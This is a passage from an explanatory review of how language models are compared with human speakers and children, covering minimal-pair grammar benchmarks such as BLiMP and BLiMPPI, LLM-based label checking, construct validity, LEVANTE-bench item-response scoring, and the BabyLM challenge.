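In the pair "Tracy praises those lucky guys" and "Tracy praises those lucky guy", "those" is still inside the five-word window, but the training text may not contain "those lucky guys". The model then falls back on "lucky guys" and "lucky guy", which leave out "those", and it picks the wrong sentence if "lucky guy" is more common. The five-gram model that Warstadt and colleagues tested on BLiMP scored 88% on pairs like the one about the chair and 50% on pairs like this one. Across all such templates, adding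 an adjective lowered its accuracy by 35 points on average, compared with three to five points for the neural models.

Sometimes the important word is outside the window. *BLiMPPI* gives the example "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk". Replacing "No" with "The" makes "ever" ungrammatical. But a five-gram model predicts "ever" from only the four words before it, "condition of lactose intolerance", so "ever" is equally probable in both versions. The model therefore gives a higher probability to the version with the more common opening.

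BLiMPPI has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, most of them made by removing or replacing a negative word in a real sentence. For example, "It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore" becomes "It suddenly did seem to matter anymore". Its developers trained a five-gram model for each language, on a gigabyte of text for English and a comparable amount for nearly every other language. They called a pair *n-gram solvable* if the model for its language gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

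| Model | Solvable pairs | Unsolvable pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, trained on 100 MB of one language | 93.5% | 73.6% | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 81.5% | 11.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 97.9% | 94.8% | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 |

Solvability predicted the models' mistakes better than any other factor the developers examined. By comparison, scores for the multilingual models differed by only 0.3 points between languages that restrict such words almost entirely to negative sentences and languages that use them more freely. Within each model family, the difference in scores between solvable and unsolvable pairs shrank as the models got larger.

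This doesn't prove that the smaller models rely on short sequences, since unsolvable pairs may be harder for other reasons. For instance, every model did worse when the polarity item was further from the word that permits it. Gemma 27B's 96.1% on the unsolvable pairs is easier to interpret, because a model that knew only five-word sequences could not have scored that high.

The label "solvable" is also too strong, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If the five-gram model had useful evidence on a quarter of the pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score 62.5%, close to its actual average of 63.2%. Many "solvable" pairs may therefore contain no shortcut, which would make the effect of real shortcuts look smaller.

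The n-gram baseline's score also varies by language. It scored only 34.1% in Persian and 40.7% in Turkish, where negation is part of the verb and a model that works with whole words can't recognise it. It scored about 89% in Finnish and Lithuanian because the developers kept the negation in those pairs and replaced the polarity item with an ordinary word like "somebody", producing combinations that hardly ever occur. The score can therefore depend on how well the baseline suits the language and on how the developers altered the sentences.

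Unsolvable pairs may also include some with wrong labels. If the supposedly bad sentence is fine, both the five-gram model and a good language model may give it the higher probability. Speakers checked samples of BLiMPPI's pairs in 17 of the languages, and in 9.6% of their judgements they said the pair lacked the intended contrast. The figure for English was 30%, though it came from one person checking 30 pairs. Some of the faulty English pairs relied on "anyone", which can appear without a negation in sentences like "She talks to anyone". Two-thirds of a typical sample were pairs that models had got most strongly right or wrong, so these rates aren't estimates for the whole set. The developers corrected or removed the faulty pairs they found.

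### Do speakers share the labels?

For BLiMP, about 20 people judged each of five pairs from every template. A majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, but individuals chose it only 88.6% of the time.

These figures differ because a majority vote cancels out occasional mistakes by individual judges, but not disagreement with the label that most judges share. If every judge had an 88.6% chance of choosing the intended sentence in every pair, independently of the others, that sentence would fail to win a majority of 20 judges in only about 1 in 40,000 pairs. It actually failed in about 1 in 28, so the disagreement must be concentrated in certain pairs. For example, judges might choose the intended sentence 91% of the time in most pairs but only 35% of the time in a few.

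The majority figure is therefore better for judging the labels, and the individual figure for judging how one person does on the test. Neither is much evidence about any single template. Warstadt and colleagues kept a template if a majority supported the label in at least four of its five pairs, and they rejected only two templates. They did not check the other 995 pairs from each template. A template with one wrong label in five would still pass about 74% of the time.

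Popa and colleagues had 50 to 56 people judge every hand-written item in their Romanian set. A majority supported the label in 487 of the 488 items that contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. On average, two people who judged the same item agreed 93.1% of the time. These results are unusually clean, though the researchers had already left out about 20 items with flaws or no consistent answer. Having more judges gives a better estimate of how strongly speakers support each label. If 80% of speakers support a label, the standard error is about nine percentage points with 20 judges and under six with 50.

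### Letting language models check the labels

Finding 50 speakers is slow and expensive, especially for a small language, so benchmark builders may want to have a language model check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using 348 English pairs from BLiMP's human check and 1,693 pairs from a Quebec French set. About 20 people had judged each English pair, and 12 had judged each French one. For 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs, at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence. Tang and Qu do not call these labels wrong, since the judges may speak different dialects or disagree about a borderline case.

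Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked every pair by choosing the better sentence and, separately, rating single sentences from 1 to 5. Tang and Qu compared the models with panels of one, three or five human judges, and used the remaining judges to decide which labels people rejected.

| Who checked | English: rejected labels found | English: agreement with remaining judges | French: rejected labels found | French: agreement with remaining judges |
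|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 86.9% | 50% | 86.2% |
| Majority of five people | 44% | 93.4% | 49% | 92.9% |
| A model choosing a sentence | 9–20% | 93.7–95.3% | 38–46% | 90.3–91.4% |
| A model rating each sentence | 38–52% | 81.2–90.1% | 68–75% | 73.5–79.0% |

In English, the models that chose between sentences agreed with people more often than a five-person panel did, but found far fewer of the labels that people reject. Agreement is a poor measure of a checker because most labels are good. A checker that approved every English label would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time and find no bad labels.

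Rating the sentences separately found more of the rejected labels but also raised many false alarms. On a measure that combines the two, the best model in English scored 0.254, compared with 0.239 for one person and 0.331 for a panel of three. Only 19 English labels were rejected, so the difference between the best model and the panel could easily be due to chance.

Tang and Qu then examined how deleting the pairs that a model flags would affect a benchmark's scores. They ran ten open language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both sets. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs flagged by the main filter, Gemini's ratings, than on pairs it accepted. The same pattern appeared for every combination of tested model and checker.

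All the checkers flagged a French pair about a painter who makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolour. Eleven of the 12 judges preferred the version that calls these "matériaux" (materials), while eight of the ten tested models preferred the one that calls them "médiums". The judges were choosing the sentence they found "well written", so some of them may have applied rules learned at school.

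Pairs that people flag are also hard for models, so part of this pattern is that some pairs are difficult. The difference in accuracy was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one person and 21.7 points for pairs flagged by a majority of three. The main filter therefore flagged harder pairs than one person did, but not harder pairs than the majority of three did. The checking models flagged even harder pairs when they chose between sentences, with differences of about 27 to 32 points.

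Removing every pair the main filter flagged raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which people had rejected, and kept 27 that people had rejected. Each tested model scored higher on the pairs the filter kept than on a set filtered by people. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the filter would mainly distort comparisons with human speakers, by making models look closer to people than they are.

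Tang and Qu repeated the study on 756 Dutch pairs, with every prompt and analysis set in advance. Pairs that people supported and the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder for the tested models, and removing all the flagged pairs raised scores by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. But the Dutch results are weaker evidence that models and people flag different kinds of pairs. Only one of the seven checkers (three models each used in two ways, plus a panel of all three) flagged pairs that were clearly harder than those one person flagged. The benchmark was also equally easy whether the main filter or people had filtered it.

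The likely explanation is that the checking model and the tested model were trained on similar text and give higher scores to the same wordings. But the evidence is only a correlation, and larger models may not make the same mistakes as smaller ones. Either way, developers should send the pairs a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them. The same caution applies to Machine-DevBench, which also used models to screen its items.

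Psychologists have a similar problem with items that are unexpectedly hard for one group of test-takers. Ye and colleagues explain that psychologists use statistics to find these items and then revise them to make the test fair. When the groups are people and machines, removing every such item would be a mistake, because some of them reveal the differences the benchmark is meant to detect. Someone has to check whether each item is hard because of its language or because of something irrelevant, such as the answer format.

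### From good pairs to a valid benchmark

Even if every label is right and no shortcut works, a set of pairs may not support the claim that a model "knows English grammar". That depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the broader ability. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

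#### Coverage

The items need to cover all the important parts of the ability, but the minimal-pair format makes this difficult. Because the two sentences in a BLiMP pair have to match in length, Warstadt and colleagues could test only special cases of ellipsis (leaving words out). They also had no way to mark which person a pronoun refers to, so they left out rules such as the one that stops "he" from referring to the Smurf in "He ate the hamburger when the Smurf was inside the fence". BLiMPPI leaves out comparisons and conditionals because such sentences are hard to turn into pairs.

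An overall score also depends on how many items cover each topic. BLiMP has eight templates for agreement between words like "that" and their nouns but only two for agreement between reflexives like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, so the first kind counts four times as much, for no linguistic reason. Models already handle subject-verb agreement, MultiBLiMP's main topic, so well that Babarytskyi and colleagues included it in their Ukrainian set only to check their measurements against an existing resource.

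#### Agreement between tests

If two tests measure the same ability, their results should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. A score for island constraints, for instance, should be more closely related to another test of how English forms questions than to picture vocabulary. These invented scores show why this is hard to establish with language models:

| Model | Parameters | Island pairs | Picture vocabulary |
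|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 60% | 50% |
| B | 1 billion | 64% | 46% |
| C | 50 billion | 85% | 90% |
| D | 50 billion | 89% | 86% |

Across the four models, the two scores correlate at 0.97. But between models of the same size, the one that does better on islands does worse on vocabulary. The high correlation shows only that bigger models do better on both tests. Age can produce the same kind of correlation in children, since older children do better on most tests.

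Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in results from a public leaderboard. Psychologists often look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people's test scores correlate. Applied to language models, this method produces one dominant "ability" that largely reflects model size. Kearns's alternative assumes that size affects a model's abilities and that these abilities, together with measurement error, determine its scores. It predicted results on tests left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on size and performance did. The tests covered general tasks rather than grammar, but researchers comparing any language tests across models should also check whether the tests still agree among models of similar size. This includes the correlation between *DevBench* and Machine-DevBench.

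#### Contamination

Test items may also have appeared in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this when creating a benchmark and keeping some items private. They warn that a benchmark can become less useful even if nobody trains on its items, because developers keep the methods that raise scores on it.

If a model's training data includes a published file with both sentences of every minimal pair, this contamination could make both sentences more probable, so comparing them may still be valid. Taktasheva and colleagues screened RuBLiMP for the risk that the training data included the original sentence but not the altered one. That risk also applies to most of BLiMPPI. A model that answers questions could also have memorized the published labels. This might partly explain why the checking models' answers in Tang and Qu's study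 so rarely differed from the labels in BLiMP, which have been public since 2020.

An advantage of templates is that a program can produce new sentences when the old ones become too familiar. But new words in the same template don't remove a structural shortcut, such as matching the verb to the first noun. Developers also need to vary the structures, rerun the simple baselines and have people judge a sample of the new pairs.

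## Comparing results: accuracy, difficulty and errors across ages

Dupoux's rule requires the results of people and machines to overlap, but whether they do depends on which results researchers compare. A model and a group of seven-year-olds may both get 80% of a vocabulary test right but tend to miss different words. On a word that both often miss, the children may choose a picture of something similar to the correct answer, while the model chooses an unrelated one. Researchers therefore need to compare overall accuracy, the difficulty of each item and the choice of wrong answers separately.

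### Children who saw different items

Percentages of correct answers are comparable only if everybody takes the same test. But items that suit a twelve-year-old would frustrate a five-year-old, so many children's tests are adaptive, meaning that software chooses each item to suit the child's ability. Item response theory makes the results comparable by putting ability and difficulty on one scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that child *i* gets item *j* right is

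$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}}$$

where θ is the child's ability and δ the item's difficulty. The probability is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get half of their items right, but Ana's items all have a difficulty of −1 and Ben's all have a difficulty of 1. Ana's ability is then about −1 and Ben's about 1. On an item with a difficulty of 0 that neither has seen, the formula gives Ana a 27% chance of answering correctly and Ben a 73% chance. This works only if researchers know the difficulty of both sets of items on the same scale, which they can learn by first giving overlapping sets to many children.

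Tan and colleagues used scores of this kind in *LEVANTE-bench*, with an extra term for guessing. On an item with four pictures, this term raises the predicted success rate of a child whose ability equals the item's difficulty from 50% to 62.5%.

The Rasch model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. A machine that does well on fractions and badly on counting doesn't fit on a scale built from children's answers. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated difficulty from the children alone and compared it with how often each model got each item right.

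### Measuring the difference between wrong answers

Suppose children and a model choose among four pictures as follows:

| | Right picture | Similar object | Second wrong picture | Unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Model | 70% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Their accuracy is equal, but their mistakes differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's proportions *m* are from the children's proportions *d*:

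$$D=\sum_k d_k\ln\frac{d_k}{m_k}=0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.20}\approx 0.21$$

The two pictures with matching proportions add nothing. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and identical proportions would give 0.

The divergence usually reflects both accuracy and the choice of errors, but it splits exactly into two parts. The first compares the proportions of right and wrong answers, and is 0 here. The second is the share of children who were wrong (0.30) times the divergence among the wrong choices (0.69), which gives 0.21. Reporting both parts would show whether a model makes the same mistakes as children or only matches their accuracy. Easy items provide little information about mistakes. If only 2% of the children and 2% of the model's answers were wrong, the same mismatch among the wrong choices would add only 0.014 nats.

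The formula divides by zero if a model never chooses one of the pictures. Tan and colleagues avoided this by adding a trillionth to each proportion. If the model in the example chose the right picture every time, its divergence from the children would be about 7.4 nats with this method, but about 0.5 if a hundredth were added instead. The size of the result therefore depends largely on an arbitrary constant.

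The number of runs also matters. If a model had exactly the children's probabilities, ten runs would miss at least one of the two 5% pictures about 85% of the time. Each missing picture would add more than a nat, so the model could appear to match the children poorly.

### LEVANTE-bench

*LEVANTE-bench* (June 2026) has 309,108 answers from the 1,547 children. Its six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, math, completing visual patterns, reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions, and mental rotation. Tan and colleagues tested 19 open vision-language models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, along with GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every English item at least ten times, with the options in varying order.

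Larger models were more accurate. They did relatively well on the two language tasks and math, but poorly on visual patterns, and all were close to chance on mental rotation. Task difficulty for the larger and more accurate models also correlated more strongly with task difficulty for children. But even for the commercial models, this correlation was significantly lower than the correlation between random halves of the children.

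That gap is weak evidence about language. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the models' high vocabulary scores and very low mental rotation scores. A correlation across six tasks depends heavily on each task.

Within tasks, the difficulty of items for models correlated only modestly with their difficulty for children, though the correlation was slightly higher for larger models. Relative to the rest of the math test, addition was easier for children than for models, and fractions were harder. In sentence understanding, the kinds of items that were hard for models and for children were more similar. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every math item in the comparison right, so their scores had no variation to correlate with the children's. The probabilities they assigned to the right answers might still vary, but the companies don't reveal them.

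To compare wrong answers, the researchers grouped children by ability, because abler children saw harder items. On sentence understanding, math and reasoning about other people, larger models' errors were closer to those of abler children, and the smallest models' errors were closer to those of less able children, who were often younger. On vocabulary, the gap between the models' errors and the children's depended more on the particular model and changed little with the children's ability.

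Tan and colleagues conclude that small models can match less able children's errors. As in *DevBench*, guessing could produce part of this match. The trillionth may also exaggerate the pattern, because it gives a large model that always picks the right picture a huge divergence from less able children.

The models aren't stages in one learner's development either. Tan and colleagues couldn't follow a single model as it learned because they knew of no major family of vision-language models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training).

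### How many words a learner gets

Comparing how people and machines learn over time, as Dupoux proposed, also requires knowing how much language each has received. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits the text participants can use to train a model. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The table compares the challenge's two main tracks with Dupoux's estimate for children and with Llama 3.1.

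| Learner | Size of the input | Total including repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age four | 8–44 million words | The same |
| BabyLM, Strict-Small track | Up to 10 million words | Up to 100 million words |
| BabyLM, Strict track | Up to 100 million words | Up to 1 billion words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Over 15 trillion tokens | – |

The smaller track gives a model about as much language as a child hears, but lets the model train on it ten times. Choshen and colleagues allow some repetition because people can learn from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) object in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* that the organizers haven't justified this assumption about how children learn syntax.

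The kind of language differs as well. Only 28.4 million of the 100 million words the organizers supply come from transcribed conversations with children. The rest includes children's books, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia, and participants may use other text instead. According to Bazin and colleagues, the model with the best language scores in the smaller track in 2025 was not trained on any speech to children.

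### What BabyLM tests and has found

In 2025, the organizers added tests of whether models behave like people to their tests of grammar and general knowledge. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe four:

- **Past tense:** People say what they think the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed" is. The model's probabilities for "veeded", "ved" and "vode" should match the proportions of people who choose each form.
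- **Nouns from adjectives:** The model should match people's choices between forms such as "cormasiveness" and "cormasivity".
- **Reading:** Words with high surprisal should be the ones that adults take longer to read.
- **Word learning:** The model should learn words in roughly the same order as children do.

The models that did best on language tasks weren't the most like people. In this table, GPT-BERT is a baseline that the organizers trained using the previous year's winning design, and the other models won an award in 2025.

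| Model | Track | Similarity to people | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS-IT | Strict | 20.4 | 52.9 |
| Simple Diffusion | Strict | 12.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT | Strict | 26.5 | 60.2 |
| MoEP | Strict-Small | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | Strict-Small | 8.4 | 58.3 |

MoEP did particularly well on word learning. Participants also had to submit checkpoints, which showed that abilities developed differently. BLiMP scores rose as training continued, while scores for invented past tenses stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. The ability to predict reading times wasn't strongly related to the amount of training.

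The 2026 challenge kept the limits and the checkpoints and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from a shared 100 million words. One entry, by Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, tests whether models learn better if they work out how to divide words into pieces during training. These are the results for the two new models and two conventional ones in the Strict track:

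| Model | BLiMP | Reading | Word learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (conventional) | 74.7% | 6.9 | −11.6 |
| SubSegGPT (new) | 78.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| DeBERTa (conventional) | 74.0% | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| SubSegDeBERTa (new) | 78.2% | 2.5 | −20.5 |

The new models were better at grammar but worse at predicting how long people take to read words. No model in either track scored above zero on word learning. A negative score means that words children learn early tended to be ones the model learned late. Five of the eight scores were exactly 0.00, which would be unlikely for real correlations, so the procedure may not have produced a usable estimate for those models.

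The word-learning test compares models with children only indirectly. It measures a word's surprisal in web pages at successive checkpoints, fits a curve to estimate when the model learned the word, and compares this estimate with parents' reports of when children began to say it. *From Exposure to Expectation* points out that surprisal describes how predictable a word is on one occasion, while children learn a word over many encounters. How often children hear a word may therefore matter more. *Baby Scale* (2026) provides a useful check. It trains models on individual children's language input and tests whether a model's probabilities predict the age of acquisition better than word frequency does.

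### Children speed up, and language models don't

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compares the shape of learning rather than the order of words. The study covers 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents reported at least three times which words their child said. Frank applied the Rasch model to these reports, with words as the items, and let each child's ability grow with age *t*:

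$$\theta_i(t)=\xi_i+\kappa_i\ln\!\left(\frac{t}{18\text{ months}}\right)+\text{constant}$$

Here ξ is how efficiently the child learns and κ is how quickly ability grows. If κ is 1, every encounter with a word counts equally at any age. If κ is above 1, later encounters count more.

The average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups of children. With a κ of 10.6, a child with a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months has a 25% chance at 20 months. If κ were 1, the chance would rise only to 11%.

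Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversations with children. The models' learning curves for individual words had slopes of around 1, whether Frank followed one model through training or trained separate models on increasingly large samples. The models also varied much less than the children did.

This could help explain why children's progress varies much less than the amount of speech they hear. In Frank's model, a child who hears a tenth as much speech reaches the same ability at 10^(1/κ) times the age. A word that would otherwise appear at 20 months appears at about 25 months if κ is 10.6, but at 200 months if κ is 1. The calculation assumes that hearing less speech doesn't reduce κ itself, which may be false if children speed up because the words they know help them learn others.

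Part of the acceleration may have causes outside language. Frank notes that memory and processing speed improve over the same period, and that parents' reports also reflect how well a child can speak. A language model doesn't mature or have to pronounce words. But a test given only at age three could miss the difference in learning, because two learners can reach the same vocabulary along very different curves.

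### What an overlap can hide

Learners can give the same answers for different reasons. To turn "The boy can sing" into a question, a child could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Can the boy sing?" They differ on "The boy who is smiling can sing", where the first rule wrongly gives "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Learners who follow different rules would therefore get the same score on a test made only of simple sentences.

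Bazin and colleagues report that the best of the small language models they reviewed scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, not far below the 89% for individual adults. But on PoSH-Bench, which concentrates on constructions that rarely occur in speech to children, GPT-2 scored 65% after 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, even after training on more text.

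The children who judged Mr. Caveman's answers differed in ways that the group averages didn't show, and a single item can't show such differences. If 70% of children choose the right picture, perhaps 70% know the word and the rest don't, or perhaps every child is unsure and would choose correctly 70% of the time. Each child normally answers an item only once, so the two cases look the same. Running one model ten times measures how much its answers vary, which corresponds only to the second case. Researchers can tell the cases apart by giving several related items, since in the first case children who know one word should do better on the others.

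A study may also fail to find a difference just because it was small. If 20 children answer a question and 70% get it right, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 90%, so a model that scores 60% seems to match them. With 2,000 children, the interval is about 68% to 72%, and the same model clearly differs. If any overlap counts as success, researchers can make a model more likely to succeed by testing fewer children.

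A better approach is an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they can ignore, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. To show that a model is within five points of children who score 70% on a question, they would need about 230 children, even if the two observed scores were identical.

### Models as theories of children's learning

One reason to study these models is to test claims about what is impossible. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children's input fits too many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints specific to language. A model without such constraints that learned the same grammar from realistic input would be a counterexample, even if it learned in a very different way. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, argue that the first BabyLM challenge showed that models can learn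 robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet by cognitively plausible means.

Bazin and colleagues don't think the models' results refute the argument, because the models do worst on the constructions that matter most to it. Those failures don't show that children have inborn grammar either, since another kind of model might succeed.

Models also allow experiments that nobody could do with children, such as removing a construction from everything a learner hears. But the results apply to children only if the model responds to its input as they do. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that with so little text, a model's design and training method largely determine what it learns. Researchers would need independent evidence that those choices resemble something in children. The paper also objects to confusing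 what children hear with how adults process language. BabyLM's reading test has the same problem, because it compares adult readers with models trained partly on child-directed speech.

Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the models learn as children do, because childlike training text has little consistent effect on the models' scores. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because GPT-2 did better in one of the studies they review when trained on childlike text than on Wikipedia, and children in some communities learn to talk although adults rarely speak to them directly.

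A more direct test would compare children. Models like those in *Baby Scale*, each trained on one child's input, could show whether a model learns a word sooner when the child hears it more often or in more informative sentences.
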